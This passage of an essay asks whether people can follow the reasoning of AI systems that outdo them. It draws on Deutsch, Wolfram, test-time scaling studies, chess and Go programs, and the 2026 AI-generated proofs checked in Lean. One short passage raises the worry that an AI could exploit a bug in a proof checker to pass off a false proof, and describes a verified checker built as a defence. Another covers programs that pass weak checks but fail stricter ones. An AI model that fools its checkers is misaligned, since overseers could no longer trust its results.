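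Deutsch's supporters can reply that the highest threshold may be easy to cross. The eight cases of Rule 110 are enough for universal computation, the highest level, and the engineers who built the first programmable computers reached it almost at once. If explaining works in the same way, the first species to explain anything could explain everything. Only a species that explains things builds a civilisation and asks how its mind compares with others, so it would be no coincidence that the species asking the question had crossed the highest threshold.

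This removes the coincidence, but humans still might not be universal explainers. If there were five thresholds and civilisation needed only the first, the first species to cross it would still build cities, see no other animal that explained things, and perhaps conclude that it was universal. As with Hall's evidence, our history would look the same on either view. The argument therefore depends on whether explanation is like computation, which has a low threshold and none above it, or like chess, where a better player is always possible.

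Even the chess comparison allows for some universality, because a beginner who knows the rules can make any legal move a grandmaster can, and can often understand the move when someone explains it. Deutsch is concerned with what people can understand, and differences in skill show only that people vary in how well they find things out for themselves.

### What tools and communities add

Boudry and colleagues take a position between Deutsch and McGinn. They distinguish two limits that the mysterians tend to conflate. In representational closure, we can't form an accurate theory of some part of the world. In imaginative closure, we have the theory but can't intuitively grasp what it describes.

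Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Nobody can picture one, but mathematicians still understand a good deal about it. Each corner of an ordinary cube corresponds to a list of three numbers, each 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners. For a tesseract the list has four numbers, which gives 16 corners. An edge joins two corners whose lists differ in exactly one place, so each corner has four edges. Since every edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. We can also work out how these numbers would change with a fifth dimension.

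Quantum mechanics creates a dilemma for the mysterians. If they count it as closed to us because nobody finds it intuitive, then a subject can be closed to us and still have a very successful science, and we might have an equally successful science of consciousness. If they say it is not closed, then feeling baffled by something else is weak evidence that it is closed.

The second confusion, according to Boudry and colleagues, is between a bare brain and one with tools. We can't see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound, but instruments translate both into forms we can sense. Writing extends our memory, and climate scientists use computers to solve equations that no person could. Other people extend our minds too. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle, but the scientific community does. Because people can combine these aids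 in endless new ways, Boudry and colleagues want the mysterians to show that no possible combination would bring us closer to solving a supposed mystery.

Nobody can survey every possible combination of tools to show that an explanation is closed to the human mind, and Deutsch can't show that some combination will always work. The argument about tools does succeed against Pinker's and Chomsky's evolutionary reasoning, which concerns brains without tools. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, had already rejected the inference from the limits of unaided brains to limits on what humans can understand with tools.

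The argument is less helpful when the other mind is a superintelligence, because the superintelligence might itself be one of the tools. A community that consults an AI, applies its theories and checks its predictions has representational access to whatever the AI has worked out, even if every human in it is as ignorant of the reasons as Searle is of Chinese. The argument supports a bounded gap only if people who use the tools still do some of the understanding themselves, as an astronomer using a telescope still has to interpret what she sees.

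Boudry and colleagues also think science is more likely to slow down gradually than to stop abruptly, with each advance taking more resources than the last. This is broadly compatible with the bounded gap in principle, but in practice a superintelligence with far more resources could go on making discoveries long after they had moved beyond our means.

We may be unable to understand some descriptions of the world even if no part of the world itself is closed to us. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) connects this possibility with the idea of alien scientists whose theories we could not read. Physicists faced a mild version of this problem in 1926, when they found that Heisenberg's mechanics, written with tables of numbers, and Schrödinger's, written with waves, gave the same predictions. Many of them disliked Heisenberg's version and were relieved to have Schrödinger's.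 An AI might similarly have a theory that is unintelligible to us, while we have a clumsier one of the same facts. We would then fail to understand the AI's thoughts but still have access to everything those thoughts were about.

### Wolfram's bigger brains

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), starts from a principle much like Aaronson's ceiling, that beyond a low threshold all systems can perform computations of the same sophistication. But he thinks this explains little about minds, because brains do a particular kind of computation. They take in a great deal of information and need shortcuts to reduce it to a few decisions.

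In Rule 110, for example, the only way in general to find out what row 1,000 looks like is to work out the 999 rows above it. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. But if a small pattern is drifting sideways at a steady rate, you can say at once where it will be a hundred rows later, as long as nothing collides with it. He calls this kind of regularity a pocket of reducibility. He thinks that every concept and scientific law depends on one, and that there are infinitely many still to find.

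A bigger brain could hold more of these pockets in mind at once. Human languages have around 30,000 common words, while artificial neural networks can contain millions of clusters of activity that act somewhat like concepts, most of which have no name. With more working memory, a bigger brain could also follow more deeply nested sentences and build more layers of abstraction, each based on the ones below. It might notice analogies between fields that no human has time to learn together. Wolfram gives the example of quadcopters, small aircraft with four rotors. People never managed to fly them until digital controllers made most of the adjustments, because there were too many to make at once.

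On this view, no finite mind is universal in Deutsch's sense. Each can understand a limited range of things, larger minds can understand more, and some things are beyond all of them. Wolfram suspects that combinators, a notation about a century old that builds every computation out of a few abstract symbols, may be beyond anything that works like a brain, however large. If he is right, a superintelligence would share this limit with us.

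Wolfram's own experience gives mixed evidence. He says that most higher abstractions don't feel structurally different once you understand them, and that the same patterns of reasoning usually carry over. He has spent more than four decades designing a programming language, and ideas in it that once seemed baffling now require only education, not a bigger brain, as Deutsch would expect. But Wolfram also finds that people can usually climb only one level of abstraction at a time, after months or years of getting used to examples, and he thinks some networks of concepts may need more brainpower than we have. He offers no experiment that would show whether a concept requires more brainpower or just more education, and his evidence about bigger brains comes mostly from animals and neural networks smaller than a human brain.

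Wolfram compares a human talking with a bigger brain to a dog at a philosophy discussion, which catches only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". But he also expects the bigger brain to be able to give us a rough version of its ideas, as one might for a five-year-old. These comparisons suggest quite different futures, because a child can build on a rough explanation, while the dog will never understand more of the philosophy however much it hears. A child who hears that the Moon is always falling but keeps missing the Earth has learned something true. She may work out for herself that the Moon would come down if it stopped moving sideways, and she can learn to calculate its orbit later.

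## Whether more time makes up for less ability

If a superintelligence exceeded people only in speed, memory and knowledge, people could follow any particular piece of its thinking by working on it for longer. Nobody can test this directly yet, but researchers have given extra time to weaker test-takers, chess players and computer programs, and some have compared the results with those of stronger ones.

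### Two curves

Suppose a strong solver can do nearly all the puzzles in a book in an hour each, and weaker solvers may take as long as they like. Each step down in ability might multiply the time needed by the same factor. If the factor is ten, a solver one step down needs ten hours per puzzle, and a solver six steps down needs a million hours, or 114 years. Or a weaker solver's success rate might level off, with 40% of the puzzles solved at ten hours each, 45% at a hundred, and still 45% at a million.

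If the gap is bounded, the first curve should appear however large the difference in ability. The opposing view requires the second curve for only some of the puzzles.

Over a short run of attempts, a solver with a small chance of success can look the same as one with no chance. If each independent attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance and five hundred give more than 99%. When p is 0.1%, the solver needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same chances. When p is zero, no number of attempts is enough. A hundred failures can't distinguish these last two cases, because a solver with a 0.1% chance will fail a hundred times in a row about nine times out of ten.

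### Extra time on tests

Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Edward Curley tested the effect of extra time on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, in *Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores* (2004). They kept each section at 30 minutes but cut the verbal questions from 35 to as few as 23, and the maths questions from 25 to as few as 17, which gave students up to about 50% more time per question. They compared scores on the questions that appeared in both the long and short versions.

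The extra time added less than 10 points to verbal scores and less than 30 to maths scores, on a scale from 200 to 800. High scorers tended to gain more than low scorers, so the extra time if anything widened the gap. Students with scores of 400 or below gained nothing, presumably because they had already done everything they knew how to do.

Rankings also stay mostly the same when there is no time limit. Ronald Hamel and Verena Schmittmann (2006) compared psychology students' scores on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people pick the missing piece of an abstract pattern, with a 20-minute limit and without one. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.75. Some students changed places, so the short test partly measures speed, but most who did well in 20 minutes also did well without a limit.

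How people do with an extra half hour on a test is weak evidence of how they would do with an extra century. Test takers also have to use what they already know, whereas Deutsch was thinking of years of learning when Patel asked him about adults who can't total a deposit slip.

Years of learning improve people's abilities in some fields but not in others. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on expertise and notes that novices typically deliberate carefully but often do badly because they don't know which facts matter. An experienced firefighter recognises the kind of fire and knows what to do. People learn to do this through practice, but only if they find out whether their judgments were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day and become very good. Parole officers and clinical psychologists get much poorer feedback, and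 in fields like theirs experienced people may do little better than beginners. A person who spent a thousand years thinking about a superintelligence's ideas without learning which guesses were wrong might make as little progress as Vinge's sped-up dog.

### Kasparov against the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov began a game of chess over the internet against the World Team, which anyone could join and which chose its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move. The World Team had 30 hours, with 12 for its analysts to write recommendations and 18 for its members to discuss them and vote. In a tournament, players average a few minutes a move.

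The World Team played well. One of its four young advisers, the 15-year-old American women's champion Irina Krush, found a queen move that nobody had played in any recorded game, and the team chose it as its tenth move. A few moves later, many commentators thought the World had at least an equal position. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

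The team's size alone doesn't explain how close the game was, because Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996. The 1999 team was better organised. Krush kept a tree of all the suggested moves and the replies that refuted them, so people could build on each other's work, and the team followed her recommendation on every turn from move 10 to move 50. She also had help from Russian grandmasters and volunteers running chess software. Much of the best analysis therefore came from a few strong players and some computers, and most of the 50,000 participants only voted.

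Another reason the game is a poor test of time against ability is that Kasparov had plenty of time too. Simultaneous exhibitions are a better test. A grandmaster who plays 30 amateurs at once walks from board to board, so each amateur has about 30 times as long to think about a move as the grandmaster. The grandmaster usually wins nearly every game.

### Problems shared among many people

Turing's clerk could stop at any moment and leave a note for the next clerk, because the note had to record only the current step. The volunteers in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* tried something similar, each working on a maths problem for about ten minutes before handing it on in a shared document. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page record of everything others had tried. But the same person made progress when the previous notes ended with a clear next step, such as writing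 a fast test for prime numbers.

The groups found the problems hard to solve. But one of the people behind the project said little could be concluded from this, because the cause might have been the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

The research non-profit Ought (2020) ran a more careful trial of factored cognition, the idea that many people each doing a small piece of thinking can replace one person doing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the combined estimates made any step look weak, the claim counted as false.

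The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim without its argument did no better than chance. When judges saw the full argument, the verdicts were right for 69% of the claims, but only after the researchers picked the cut-offs that best fit the data. Three other choices of cut-off gave between 55% and 67%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. Even with the best cut-offs, the method accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims.

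One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was spread across the text, so no short quotation conveyed it. Corbin's patient human would have the same trouble with any idea whose parts mislead on their own.

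Ought expected larger trees and better instructions to help, but had not yet tried them. One person could also have done these judges' task alone in a few minutes, so the trial shows how much can be lost by dividing the work, but not what a group could achieve on a problem too big for any of its members.

### Training against thinking time in Hex

Programs are easier to study than people, because an experimenter can change a program's ability and its thinking time separately. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied programs that play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The programs used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, using the network to estimate which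 ones are promising. More training improves the network's estimates, and a larger tree gives the program longer to think.

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. He rated the snapshots by having each pair play 1,024 games. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 rating points, enough to win about 95% of games.

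He then varied the search on the largest board from one position to 512. A program with a tenth of the training could make up for it by searching about 15 times as much. At that rate, a hundredfold difference in training would require 225 times as much search, and a thousandfold difference 3,375 times. This is the first curve, because each tenfold drop in training multiplies the search needed by the same factor.

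Two other findings are consistent with a bounded gap. Playing strength grew smoothly with computation, without the jumps that might have meant a network had suddenly acquired some key insight. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the time, which is what would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won. If the numbers stand for ideas, the stronger player just has more ideas of the same kind. Jones thought the match might be a coincidence.

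In practice, however, more search makes up for a weaker network only up to a point. As its search grows, each snapshot's strength follows an S-shaped curve, rising steeply at first and then levelling off. In principle, a program that searched every position would play perfectly with even the worst network. But each of the 81 cells on the largest board can be black, white or empty, which allows about 4 × 10³⁸ arrangements, and the largest search in the experiment visited 512. A program's success rate can therefore stay flat over any practical amount of time and still eventually reach 100%.

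Even if the same multiple of extra time could always make up for each step in ability, this would be of little practical help across a wide gap. If a superintelligence were ten such steps above us, and each step multiplied the time we needed by 15, we would need about 580 billion times as long, or 66 million years for each hour of its thinking.

Nobody knows whether the rate applies this far outside Hex. Neumann and Gros found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) that strength grows with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but this doesn't show how much extra thinking time helps in those games. The rules of all these games also give a complete list of legal moves, which favours the weaker player because the best move is always one of the listed options. A person working on a scientific problem has no such list, and may never think of the idea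 that solves it.

### Repeated sampling

Language models choose their words partly at random, so researchers can give a weak model more time by asking it the same question again. Bradley Brown and colleagues did this up to 10,000 times per question in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). Pythia-160M, a model thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, solved 0.27% of a set of competition maths problems in one attempt. Within 10,000 attempts, it produced a correct answer to 57% of the problems, although some may have been lucky guesses because many of the answers are small whole numbers. The Pythia models failed every attempt at a set of programming contest problems.

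So the same family of models followed the first curve on one task, but its curve on another looked completely flat. Brown and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too little computer code.

A model that generates thousands of answers also needs a way to pick out a correct one. The larger model, Llama-3-8B, produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the maths problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4% in 10,000. When the researchers chose a single answer without the answer key, by majority vote or by having another model rate the answers, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

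Imperfect tests cause a similar problem. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) that weaker models wrote more programs that passed a simple set of checks but failed a stricter one. Repeated attempts therefore could not raise the weaker models' accuracy to that of a sufficiently strong model's first attempt.

If a model has a reasonable chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks quickly as it makes more of them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explained that the success rate across a set of problems still climbs slowly because the set usually includes many problems on which the chance of success is tiny, and these make up more and more of the unsolved ones. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found the same division when they let a model spend longer on each maths problem. The model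 could beat one about 14 times its size on problems it could sometimes solve, but the extra computation made very little difference on the hardest problems.

It isn't clear how often better training gives a model an ability that the weaker version lacks altogether. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training that rewards correct answers. The trained models did better in one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts, often hundreds. This suggests that the training mostly made the models quicker to find solutions they could already find. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) continued such training for much longer and reported tasks on which the original model failed no matter how many times it tried.

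Thinking for longer can also make an answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues asked models simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. Some models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, because they began to use those details in their answers. A person who goes over a decision too many times can also start to give weight to irrelevant details.

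### The Erdős runs

Mathematical proofs avoid the problem of recognising a right answer, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI models this way on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose the problems for their difficulty and interest. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, a time limit of 72 hours and no human help.

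A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The four other models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Astra could spend more than $300 because OpenAI had not yet published its prices, and the researchers metered it at Sol's price, which is about half of Astra's. To correct for this, they did not count a third solution, which had cost $405.

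They then ran Astra again on most of the problems, often with larger budgets.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

All the attempts cost over $220,000 and raised the number of problems solved from two to five. Problems 548 and 571 show that one failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* had reported a milder case with an older model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both.

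The 172 failures are harder to interpret. If Astra had a 2% chance of success on every attempt, it would fail 172 times in a row only about 3% of the time, so its average chance on these problems is probably below 2%. It could still be 1%, which at roughly $1,100 an attempt (the average over all the runs) would mean spending about $110,000 to solve one problem. Three attempts per problem are too few to distinguish a 1% chance from zero. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) suggests that future work systematically measure how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts.

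Some failures may also come from difficulty writing the proof in Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of another Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved in 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

The extra money went to the strongest model, so the runs don't show whether a weaker one would have caught up. Sol costs about half as much per token as Astra, so its $300 bought about twice as many tokens as Astra used in its most expensive solution of problem 74, and more than ten times as many as in its cheapest, but Sol still failed. If Sol is only a slower Astra, it is probably more than twice as slow on this problem, though one attempt isn't enough to establish that.

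In other cases, weaker models did catch up. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the commentator Zvi reported that Sol and Fable could also prove one of the ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups, once people asked them to. By then, the people asking already knew the answer, which the first solver had to find without help.

A more expensive system doesn't always solve more problems, either. In an experiment on research mathematics described by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the most successful system cost $3,186, while another cost nearly $4,800. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved several of the problems for $117.

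According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. So people or existing AI systems could solve at least 12 problems that Astra didn't solve in these runs. To tell which curve those problems belong to, we would need to know whether the new solutions came from more computation or from a better model.

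Problem 1 allows a rough comparison with human effort. It asks how large the biggest number in a set must be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. Erdős worked on it in 1931, and mathematicians had still not settled it 95 years later. Astra's quicker disproof took 27 hours, about one thirty-thousandth of that time. But nobody knows how many hours people spent on the problem, and Astra could draw on a library of their published work. Mathematicians might have found the counterexample in another ten years, or never, so the ratio doesn't show how much more time they would have needed.

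## What people can learn from and check in systems that outdo them

The bounded gap requires only that people can understand ideas once someone explains them, as Egan's listener does. Computers already outplay everyone at chess and Go, and in 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These systems now provide some evidence about how much people learn from a machine that outdoes them, and how much they have to take on trust.

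### Lessons from chess and Go programs

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so its network may contain ideas that no player has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such ideas and teach them to people. They compared the network's internal activity along lines of play that AlphaZero preferred and lines it rejected, and looked for patterns that distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a possible concept, and kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions and that seemed to go beyond human games.

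Four top grandmasters then looked for the best move in positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and tried again with new positions. All four improved. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

This result is encouraging, but it applies only to concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. An idea with too many parts for a human brain might have been filtered out before the grandmasters saw it. Four players are also too few to show how large the effect is, and practice with unusual positions may explain some of their improvement. Because the right answer was AlphaZero's own move, a player could also have improved by noticing what sort of move the program tended to play, without seeing why it was good. But the grandmasters had only moves to learn from, and they might have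 learned more from a teacher who could put the concepts into words.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved significantly after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, which may explain part of the improvement.

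Go teachers used to warn pupils against invading a corner early, because the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the centre in return. The new programs invaded early anyway, and professionals copied them. Many now say the wall is worth less than they had thought, and they can discuss when the invasion is a mistake.

The study by Shin and colleagues can't separate copying from understanding, because a professional who had only memorised the program's openings would also score better when a program rates the moves. But people have used a machine's idea in their own games. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He used a weakness that another program had found, which is that KataGo fails to detect when an opponent slowly surrounds a large group of its stones. Pelrine studied the method and then carried it out without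 a computer's help. He could not have beaten KataGo by ordinary play, but he understood the weakness well enough to exploit it in positions he had never seen.

### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians had to judge results they couldn't fully follow long before AI systems produced any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that any such map could be replaced by a smaller one that still needed five colours. So there is no smallest map needing five colours, which means that no map needs five. A reader can follow this strategy in a few minutes, but a computer took more than a thousand hours to check the arrangements.

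In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that no mathematician had surveyed the whole proof of the four-colour theorem, so belief in the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment. Referees had similar trouble with the 1998 proof by Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then organised a computer check of the whole proof, which he announced in 2003 and finished in 2014.

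Many mathematicians now do such checks in Lean, a programming language in which the author has to spell out every definition and step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Like the work of Turing's clerk, this check requires no understanding of what the theorem is about.

Somebody still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. The obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version. But if a misstatement were true and easy to prove, Lean would accept a proof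 of it, and a careless reader might mistake it for a proof of the real theorem.

Checking a proof can also help people understand it. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that the mathematician Peter Scholze had a proof so complicated that he wasn't certain it was right. He asked Lean users to check it. According to Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze said afterwards that the work had shown him that his argument succeeded because it turned a problem about real numbers into an easier one about whole numbers.

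### The proofs of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper. OpenAI spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

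Two weeks later, mathematicians generally believed the result, mainly because the Lean code had compiled, but they had learned little from the proof. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that extracting any human understanding from it was very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

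Readers of the paper can't rely on the Lean check, either, because the Lean proof differs from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra for a Lean version of a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra used the correct factors and returned a valid proof, so Lean confirmed the claim but not the original argument for it.

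One estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper requires control over four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, whereas the closest Lean version requires five and reaches its result differently. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean hasn't shown the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

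OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and on 6 October released 722 more manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, and it revised another 14, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

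About 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard says that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had systematically run all the checks he recommends on the release, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

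Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports mixed reactions from mathematicians who tried to read the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of those without Lean proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Michael Douglas of Harvard was enthusiastic and called the release the start of a new era.

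There are signs that people can build on such results. OpenAI reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its disproof in May of an Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, has already inspired further work. This is OpenAI's own account, but mathematicians can extend a result only if they understand at least part of it.

Even checking can be slow without a Lean proof. In late October OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

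### The Riemann Hypothesis

The clearest example of a proof without understanding came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 23 years to read at ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week. An attempt at a readable version grew to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called slop, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. He also admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

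Checking the proof took a day. The people who maintain Lean and its main library declared full confidence in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was in the library before Alpöge began. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step.

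The checkers are programs too, and an AI that finds a bug in one might use it to pass off a false proof. The programmer Joachim Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this worry grew in 2026, when AI models became good at finding such bugs. He has not seen a model exploit one without being asked to. He nevertheless wrote a checker that comes with a proof, based on the axioms of set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. People can therefore protect themselves against false proofs from an author much cleverer than they are by making the checker simple and testing it separately.

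Understanding the proof is taking longer. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematicians want to know why something is true, and that this proof doesn't show them why. Maynard makes the same complaint in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Because few people had doubted the Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians had hoped to gain new ideas from a proof more than certainty. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), looks forward to learning how the proof works "as we collectively come to understand it".

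On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. At ten seconds a line, it would take about five weeks to read. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all his checks of the shorter version succeeded. He has also written a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide is still a draft and reduces the argument to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Alpöge expects someone to find a simpler route that makes most of his argument unnecessary.

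So the proof's original length is poor evidence that it is beyond human understanding. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem filled 129 pages, and specialists had understood it for about three decades when Claude produced a Lean version, which Anthropic reports took 11 days. That version has 13 million lines, according to Xena. As with the 18-page Erdős proof, the Lean code had to prove results that a paper can cite. No one yet knows whether the Riemann proof will be shortened enough for a specialist to explain it to a student. If it is, it will fit Corbin's expectation that patient people can break a large idea into parts and learn them.

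### When there is more to check than people can read

Most programmers have nothing like a Lean proof for their work, so they rely on tests and on colleagues who read each proposed change (a pull request) before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company that had set out to double their output with AI. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

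| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests that no person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. People still reviewed more changes in total than before, but the number of changes that nobody read rose ninefold. Pull requests by AI were also larger and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review rather than by getting people to review faster.

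Nothing in these figures suggests that the code was too difficult for the developers, who could presumably have understood any one change but faced too many. The same thing may be happening elsewhere, though the evidence is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the changes than on how reviewers treat AI code.

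### How a weak checker can question a strong prover

A person can sometimes check a claim without reading a whole argument for it. Suppose a taster says that two wines differ, and a man who can't tell them apart wants to test her. He tosses a coin out of her sight to choose a bottle, pours her a glass from it, and asks her which bottle it came from. If the wines are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If she gets all 20 right, he can be almost certain that the wines differ, though he still can't taste the difference. He learns nothing else from her answers, because he already knew which bottle he had poured from.

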